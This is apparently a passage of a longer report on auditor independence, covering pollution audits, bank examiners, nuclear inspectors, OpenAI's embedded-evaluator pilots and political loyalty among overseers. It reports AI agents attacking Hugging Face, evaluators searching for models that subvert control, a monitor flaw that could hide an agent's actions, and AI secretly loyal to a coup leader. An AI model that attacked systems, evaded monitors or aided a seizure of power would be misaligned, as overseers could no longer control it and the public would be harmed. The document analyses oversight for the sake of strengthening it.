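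The method is harder to apply to AI than to pollution for two reasons. A second engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon and compare two numbers in the same units, but repeating an investigation of whether a model deceives its developers would take a second team with the same access, and the two teams might disagree about what counts as deception. Assigning auditors by lottery also requires them to be interchangeable. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, so a lottery might assign a specialist in biological risks to a question about computer security.

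### Bank examiners who take turns

Instead of being assigned by lottery, two auditors can take turns. Federal and state examiners do this at many state-chartered US banks, alternating on a schedule fixed in advance. The bank can't choose the more lenient examiner, and researchers can compare how the two judge the same bank.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

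Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that it arose because state examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. A state official might hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to half the businesses in town, even if she never intends to work there.

The two kinds of examiner disagreed systematically, even though neither depended on the bank's goodwill in the way Gujarat's auditors depended on the plant's. This counts against the idea that independence is mostly a matter of pay and careers. Rotation didn't make the lenient examiners stricter, but it made their leniency visible, because a stricter colleague judged the same bank a year or so later. If two AI evaluation organisations took turns at the same company, their judgements could be compared in a similar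 way.

### Inspectors who work at the nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They have an office at the plant and live nearby, but the NRC selects, employs and promotes them. Plants pay for most of this through legally required fees to the NRC, and they do not set the inspectors' salaries.

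Once a resident inspector has met the security and radiation-safety requirements, federal rules give her the same immediate access to the site as a regular plant employee. The plant's operator may not warn staff that she is coming unless she asks it to. Another rule forbids the operator to punish employees for giving the NRC safety information.

The NRC has normally limited an inspector's tour at one site to seven years. This gives her time to learn how the plant works, and she knows from the start that she will leave. The limit is a sensible compromise, but nobody has randomly assigned inspectors to shorter and longer tours, so there is no good evidence that seven years is better than four or ten.

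### The pledges of September 2026

AI companies made similar promises after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

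Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it matters where and when a model is tested. Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and an evaluator can't examine those by querying the model from outside.

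Employee-level access settles only one of the six choices. A few days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter that covers most of the others, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for at least the following:

- The evaluator has full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs it or has other significant business with it, and no payment depends on its findings.
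- The company admits several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a limited time.
- The company can't retaliate, and the evaluator's funding survives an unflattering report.
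- Access matches that of the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The letter sets no limit on the length of a posting, and it covers later jobs only through its general rule about conflicts of interest. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted these terms. The conditions should therefore be checked against other evidence, which supports most of them. The nuclear rules contain close equivalents of the clauses on access and retaliation, and secure funding addresses the fear of losing work that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

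Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic has also endorsed having companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, so that no AI company pays its evaluator directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues for this by comparing evaluators with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Like the central fund in Gujarat, a pool would separate the fee from the company. But if each company could still pick its evaluator, the evaluator would still have a reason to please the company.

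### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses their internal workings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. The team will ask whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

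METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring system in a second assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, spent reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.

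According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. On this description, Goodfire is closer to a specialist contractor than to an auditor. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, OpenAI could not have used Goodfire as an independent evaluator if it had bought the company.

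The pilot gives evaluators far more time than they had before. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days in total.

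#### What the evaluators may see

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of records from earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can see how much OpenAI refused.

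Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider will often struggle to tell whether that is the real reason. If records would embarrass OpenAI and also reveal how it trains its models, it can withhold them and truthfully cite intellectual property.

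The rules on interviews seem the most serious limit. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the evaluators can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

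Suppose 5 of a company's 200 employees know about a fault, and the company approves 20 employees for evaluators to interview. If it picked at random, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the 20 knew. If it left out those five, the chance would be zero, and the evaluators would have no way to notice the omission. This can happen without bad faith, because a manager who lists "the relevant people" may not know who has seen the fault.

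OpenAI told the broadcaster that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. That legitimate fear is a good reason to control devices, screen evaluators for conflicts of interest and limit which company they can join next, but a weaker one for choosing whom they interview. An employee can report a broken monitor without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

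#### What they may publish

OpenAI's control over publication has loosened in about a year. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In June 2026, however, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

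METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer to examine its monitoring system. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two organisations couldn't independently disclose where it had done so, so readers couldn't know whether a short passage had been redacted or there was little to report.

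The November agreements fix that problem. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove anything simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

A second rule covers what employees tell the evaluators. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It needs independent proof, such as a log, or a formal statement from OpenAI that the claim is true, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers at least learn that a gap exists, though not whether OpenAI declined because the claim was false or because it was embarrassing.

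Transluce accepted a larger restriction. It has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full version and can act on it, so the work can still be useful. But after a year in which unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents, the restriction withholds the results that outsiders would most want to see.

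The table compares two of these pilots with the nuclear regulator's arrangement.

| Choice | Nuclear resident inspectors | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The NRC | Agreed between the two organisations | Agreed between the two; OpenAI approves each person |
| Who pays | The NRC, mostly from compulsory industry fees | Apollo's general policy is to ask for a market fee | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
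| Access | Equivalent to a plant employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | Selected models, tests and records; can request more |
| Publication | The NRC publishes its inspection reports | Own report; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Own report; redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Length | Up to about seven years | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

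The sixth choice concerns the jobs evaluators take later. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. During a cooling-off period, an evaluator may not join certain employers. The restriction does the most good if it covers both OpenAI, to protect the audit's independence, and OpenAI's rivals, to protect trade secrets.

Critics have focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. It also points to OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms break the pledge, but welcomes the pilot as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to permit. Both views can be right. Apollo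 may well find something important in four months, but if it finds nothing, its report will be weak evidence of safety because OpenAI set the limits of the search.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, and they said afterwards that they feared it was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access, and that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise.

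OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, replied to Korbak's complaint about access. Ahmad wrote that evaluators in the programme get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use, including those that matter most for checking the company's safety claims. Ahmad's reply does not explain why Korbak lost his job.

The sequence of events doesn't settle that question either, because an employee who worked closely with evaluators and then lost his job might have lost it for that reason or for an unrelated one. Records of who made the decision, when and on what grounds would be much better evidence, and an outside investigator could examine them without publishing personal details.

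The dismissals can harm the audits even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An engineer who has seen the evaluators' main contact leave may keep her doubts about a monitor to herself. The nuclear rule against retaliation gives plant employees somewhere to complain. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter has no equivalent for AI company employees, since its retaliation clause protects only the evaluators. A company that wants candid interviews could promise in the evaluators' contract that an outside body will review the dismissal of anyone who has spoken to the evaluators.

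### Payment, donors and shared careers

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy evaluation industry needs paying customers. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company.

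OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on results, according to its 2025 post on external testing. Independence requires separating payment from results, but this gives only weak protection. The plants in Gujarat got favorable readings without paying by result, because they could choose a different auditor the following year.

Refusing the fee doesn't remove this pressure completely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". In the formula above, V can be access as well as profit, because an evaluation organisation that can no longer see the latest models loses its main reason to exist.

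In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the objection by arguing that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities set up evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He cites Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a research centre and a grant-maker linked to effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work), and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. He also cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

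METR's policy is for staff to write down every potential conflict of interest in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it. Bak-Coleman applies this test and thinks a reasonable outsider would. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that support an environmental auditor.

Because METR refuses payment, OpenAI can't punish it by withholding a fee, but METR still needs funding from other sources. In 2024, it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which brings together large philanthropic donors. A grant of that size lets an organisation turn down a client's money, but a reader who wants to apply METR's test also needs to know who the donors are and what AI shares they hold.

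The objection has weaknesses too. A map of connections shows that influence is possible, but not that it changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that he made his map with extensive help from AI and that it may contain errors. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. METR and Redwood did report several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. That is hard to explain if the network exists to protect the companies, though a critic could answer that OpenAI had patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards before the public heard of them.

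Bak-Coleman's stronger point is that an evaluation meant to reassure the public fails if the public sees the evaluator as part of the industry, even if every finding is correct. The bank examiners' example suggests that a company could respond by giving a government institute, or a university team with different funders, the same access as METR or Apollo and asking both evaluators to assess the same model. The shared donors would matter much less if the findings agreed, and any differences would give readers information they couldn't get from a disclosure form.

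### What the rules require

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord on 29 September, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the November assessments support its commitments under the Accord. A company can therefore negotiate the terms of an audit and then cite that audit as evidence that it is meeting its commitments.

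California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards for "independent verification organisations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. A registry helps customers find auditors and could help a regulator exclude bad ones, but it doesn't by itself change who selects or pays them.

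People disagree about whether to go further. Bauer-Kahan argues in Jefferson Public Radio's report that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from running tests just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law demands it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

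Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and to publish a summary. The law bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or the vendor still selects and pays the auditor.

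Few employers seem to have published a bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that expects a bad result can conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and outsiders can rarely tell.

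*Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

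Those second reviews worked much like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that they tested the enforcer rather than the auditor. The city's rules on auditor independence were reasonable, but an employer that never hired an auditor had little reason to expect an inspection. Applicants the software rejects usually don't know that it scored them, so they are unlikely to complain.

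## How political loyalty changes overseers' judgements

Government overseers can be independent of the companies they watch and still owe their jobs to a politician. The officials who enforce New York's law on hiring tools, for example, don't depend on employers for their pay, but they work for a mayor. Political loyalty, meaning allegiance to a leader, party or faction, can distort an overseer's findings.

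### How loyalty gets into a judgement

A leader who fills oversight posts with supporters may pass over better candidates, and those supporters will then catch fewer errors of every kind.

Political loyalty can also affect careers, so an overseer who fears dismissal or hopes for promotion may notice a fault and leave it out of her report. She may do this even if she doesn't share the leader's views, as long as she knows what he wants to hear.

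Even a skilled overseer with a secure job may demand more evidence before flagging an output that favours her own political side. This effect is the hardest to see in the records because her average accuracy can stay the same.

The reviewer in the signal-detection example catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs. Suppose a tenth of her cases are political. She can tell correct outputs from errors equally well in all of them, but her threshold for objecting is half a standard deviation higher when an output favours her party, and lower by the same amount when it favours the rival party.

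| Type of case | Share of her work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not political | 90% | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Favours her party | 5% | 63% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Favours the rival party | 5% | 91% | 6% | 2.9 |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |

Suppose an overseer misses 37% of the errors that help her party and 9% of those that help its rival. The size of this shift is invented, and the example assumes that errors are equally common in work that favours her party, its rival or neither. Her overall scores barely move. Planted tests drawn at random from her normal work wouldn't reveal the problem either, since only about five in 50 would be political.

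### Patronage in Brazil and the British Empire

The best evidence on hiring comes from Brazilian local government. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) tracks the careers of about two million local candidates and campaign donors. It compares supporters of parties that narrowly won the mayor's office with supporters of parties that narrowly lost it. Luck plays a large part in elections this close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

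Among the losers' supporters, 22.5% held a public job. Supporters of the winner were 10.5 percentage points more likely to hold one, an increase of 47%. Most of the increase came from jobs that don't require a competitive examination, and people who had given more support got more in return.

Shared beliefs don't seem to explain this. Recent converts did about as well as long-standing loyalists, and supporters gained nothing in neighbouring towns that their party also ran. The least competent supporters benefited most, judging by their qualifications for the job and what they had earned in the private sector. (An earlier study of ordinary party members, which Colonnelli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of this kind. Candidates and donors may have more to trade.)

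The Brazilian study measures who gets the job, not how well they do it. It applies most directly to temporary posts and posts exempt from examinations, which a new AI agency that needs staff quickly may well use. It is much less relevant to an agency that already hires by open competition.

*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) studies the performance of British colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the minister for the colonies could appoint whomever he liked. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if, for example, they shared ancestors or had attended the same elite school. Ministers lasted about three years and governors served for six, so a governor could gain or lose a connection to the minister while governing the same colony. An earlier version of the paper, Xu (2017), covers 456 governors in 70 colonies.

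Colonial governors earned 10% more when they were connected to ministers, because ministers gave them better-paid colonies. They also raised 4% less revenue a year during those periods, mainly because they granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

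The same governors did worse when they had a protector, so poor selection can't be the whole explanation. A governor with a friend in London presumably had less to fear from a bad year. An AI inspector whose minister will protect her might likewise go easier on the companies she deals with every week.

The comparison is limited because old school ties differ from party loyalty, and raising more tax from colonial subjects was good performance mainly from London's point of view. AI oversight also has no figure like annual revenue from which a patron could see how much harm a friend's slack work does.

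### Political appointees in the United States

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) compared political appointees with career civil servants as managers. The Bush administration had graded federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their design, planning, management and results. Lewis matched 614 of these programmes to the 245 heads of the bureaus that ran them. Almost three-quarters of these bureau heads were political appointees.

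Programmes run by appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower, after adjustment for programme type, budget and other differences. The gap is modest, about the difference between the 5th and 10th percentiles. Managers who had worked in the bureau before scored 4 to 5 points higher, and an extra ten months in the job was associated with about 2 more points. Appointees were better educated and had more business experience, but neither seemed to raise scores much.

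So inexperience, rather than loyalty, may explain a good part of the gap. A follow-up by Gallo and Lewis (abstract in The Monkey Cage, 2013) comes closer to measuring the effect of loyalty. Across 1,016 programmes, those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career staff.

Politics may have influenced the grades. This Republican administration graded programmes created under Democratic presidents about 3.5 points lower, which could reflect the graders' politics or real weaknesses in the programmes. Lewis argues that any favouritism would have helped the president's appointees, so the true gap may be larger.

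These results bear on who should run an AI oversight agency, rather than who should review outputs, and they don't all favour career staff. Managers who had worked in Congress, in the White House or elsewhere in public management scored 8.5 to 14 points higher on having a clear purpose and design. The first head of an AI agency might need that experience, because they have to turn a vague political promise into a workable remit.

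### When overseers disagree with the president

Political distance also has drawbacks. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They then examined contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who help choose the government's suppliers and monitor their work.

The study compares the same officer's contracts under presidents of her own party and of the other party. When the other party held the White House, cost overruns rose by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where the officer's effort probably matters most. It appeared around both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions.

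Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers gave these officers harder contracts or held back their careers. In surveys, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party was in power. Low morale therefore seems the most likely explanation, although the survey evidence is only suggestive.

Of these civil servants, procurement officers have the job most like an AI overseer's, because they monitor a company's work and can object to it. If the result carries over, an agency whose staff dislike the government's AI policy will do somewhat less careful work, particularly on its most complicated cases. But cost overruns don't usually embarrass the president, so the study can't show whether officers from his party would also be more diligent about reporting a fault that would embarrass him.

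The finding also doesn't support hiring people as a reward for their loyalty. The officers were career civil servants hired regardless of their politics, so the study measures how agreeing with the leader affects professional staff, whereas the Brazilian mayors were choosing whom to hire. If a government replaces skilled opponents with unskilled friends and then loses the next election, the workforce could end up both less skilled and at odds with its new leader.

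There is also a democratic case for loyalty. Voters elect a president partly to decide how the country should treat new technology, and their votes would count for less if evaluators who disliked his policy could block it. According to Lewis, opponents of the Pendleton Act, which created a merit-based civil service in 1883, feared that it would entrench the other party's workers or create an unresponsive aristocratic class. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that political appointees still do vital work that most career executives wouldn't enjoy.

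This is a strong argument for letting elected leaders set the criteria, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether a particular model meets them. A president can decide how much risk of cyberattack the country should accept from AI, and voters can see that decision and judge him for it. But if he has an evaluator change "fail" to "pass", voters won't know about it and can't hold him to account. The two kinds of decision are harder to separate when a criterion is vague, since whoever decides what counts as "unreasonable bias" is making policy.

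### Raters' politics and toxic posts

Unlike these studies, research on people who label online posts looks directly at an overseer's own opinions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) asked people in the US how toxic they found various posts. In one of its two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts.

More conservative raters, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Whether they were stricter or more lenient than other raters therefore depended on the post, which is the pattern in the table. Because toxicity has no agreed right answer, the study shows that the groups differed but not how often each was wrong. The posts were chosen to bring out such differences, which would be smaller in ordinary work.

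A later study, *Partisan Conflict over Content Moderation Is More Than Disagreement about Facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023), separates a double standard from a general reluctance to intervene. Americans in the experiment saw false headlines that suited one party or the other. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, mostly because the two groups differed in principle about removing content. There was also some evidence that Democrats were more willing to leave up falsehoods that helped their own side.

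An employer needs to know whether its reviewers disagree on principle or apply a double standard. It can settle a disagreement of principle by writing a clear rule about what to remove, but a reviewer with a double standard may apply even a clear rule unevenly. Party loyalty doesn't always produce disagreement, though. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Interparty Disagreement*, found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which hate speech to censor but didn't realise it.

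These studies apply to AI more directly than the other evidence here, because developers train safety filters and chatbots on similar labels. A filter trained on one group's ratings applies that group's threshold to millions of posts. Similarly, the stated preferences of the Italian and German professionals in the hiring experiment predicted their choices.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

An employer can also write a political view into the guidelines, and then even a neutral rater will produce slanted ratings. Elon Musk's company xAI employs "AI tutors" to rate and correct answers from its chatbot Grok. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". PolitiFact reports that programmers under Musk's direction worked to remove both from Grok's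 replies.

Other parts of the instructions were more even-handed. Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't. These aims are defensible, but raters still have to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and the faults their employer has told them to look for may well influence that decision.

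Looking for one side's faults skews the results even if every finding is fair. Suppose left-wing and right-wing slant each appear in 50 out of 1,000 answers. Tutors looking for left-wing slant might correctly flag 40 cases of it but only 20 of right-wing slant. Training on their corrections would then push the chatbot to the right.

The reports don't establish how much the instructions changed Grok. Snoswell attributes its antisemitic posts in 2025 more to the standing instructions that xAI gives the model before each conversation, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. He gives xAI credit for publishing those instructions. He also argues that every major chatbot reflects its makers' worldview, and that companies differ mainly in how much of this outsiders can see.

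Tutors who object to the guidelines have little protection. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of them. Engadget reports that they lost access to the company's systems after being notified, though they were due to be paid until their contracts ended. The company said it would hire many more specialists instead, so this looks like a business decision rather than a political purge. In June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, an engineer from SpaceX, another Musk company, took over the team. That isn't evidence of political selection either, but anyone on the team who thinks the guidelines are slanted has to complain to people who owe their positions to Musk, whose views shaped the guidelines.

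### ByteDance's preference for Party members

Chinese platforms have openly asked for political allegiance. At the end of 2017, regulators suspended parts of Toutiao, a news app that uses AI to choose stories for its readers. Its owner, ByteDance, immediately advertised for 2,000 content reviewers. The company confirmed the hiring to Li and Meng for their article *China's most popular news app Toutiao hiring 2,000 content reviewers*, but declined to say more.

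ByteDance advertised for people to review about 1,000 items a day, requiring a degree and preferring members of the Communist Party (TechNode, 2018). The advert also asked for "political sensitivity and judgement", according to Global Voices. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese News App Calls For Communist Party Members to Work* reports that the job paid up to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $900).

That April, after another clash with regulators, ByteDance planned to expand from 6,000 reviewers to 10,000, according to Shine's *Online media on a drive to recruit editors*. ByteDance's founder apologised for content that went against "core socialist values". Kuaishou, a rival video app, also preferred Party members when it advertised 3,000 reviewer jobs, Meng reported.

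Loyalty is arguably a qualification for this job. The reviewers had to recognise what the authorities would object to, and a Party member has probably had more practice at that. A reviewer who checks 1,000 items in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, so she needs to know the limits by heart. A Party member might catch nearly everything the Party objects to, but many of the stories she removes might be true, and her employer would count those removals as successes.

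A hit rate on planted tests therefore means little unless we know who decided the right answers. A government that wanted AI reviewers to protect its reputation could plant tests, publish high scores and call this rigorous oversight. ByteDance's job adverts are also old, and they show what the company asked for rather than whom it hired or how those people judged. Some people join the Party to help their careers, so membership is an imperfect measure of belief.

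### The US Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, says the force will also include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

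As announced, it can coordinate, review and recommend, but it has no power of its own to delay or withdraw a model. Its leaders keep the powers of their regular jobs. The FTC, for example, can sue companies for deceiving customers. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. It will also examine how agencies find out about AI-related hacks and failures. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

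The obvious criticism of Clayton is that he has no background in the tech industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) points out. *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, in the Hungarian daily Népszava, also notes that the job's scope was unclear. But Clayton has experience of oversight. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he helped to build a law firm's cybersecurity practice and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure.

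Clayton's closeness to the president's position seems a bigger problem for the report. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes an interview he gave four days before the announcement, in which he rejected a pause on more advanced models and said that existing laws could deal with harm from AI. His group now has to examine those laws. He may be right about them, and a president is entitled to an adviser who shares his aims. But because he has already given his view, readers would learn little from a finding that existing laws are enough, and much more from a finding that they aren't.

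Clayton's record as a regulator doesn't show how he would treat a company the president favours. According to Népszava, the commission brought 57 cases over digital assets while he was in charge, but Trump was sceptical of cryptocurrencies at the time. (Clayton also used to sit on the board of Apollo Global Management, which invests in AI infrastructure and is unrelated to Apollo Research.) The president can dismiss a director of national intelligence at any time, so career pressure and shared opinions both push a director towards the president's view.

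The group could make its report more convincing by publishing the evidence from each agency separately, including any disagreements. If career staff at three agencies had independently reached the same conclusion as Clayton, his earlier opinion would matter much less.

### Loyal overseers and seizures of power

In ordinary politics, loyal overseers might lead to bad policy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses a far worse danger, a coup. It starts from the observation that nobody can seize a country alone. A leader who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, officials and police to carry out his orders, and he may fail because too many of them refuse.

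They argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, because AI systems that obeyed one person could do the work of those soldiers and officials. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of a government or company, or they might have a secret loyalty that someone built in during training. A small group might also have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at, say, hacking or military planning.

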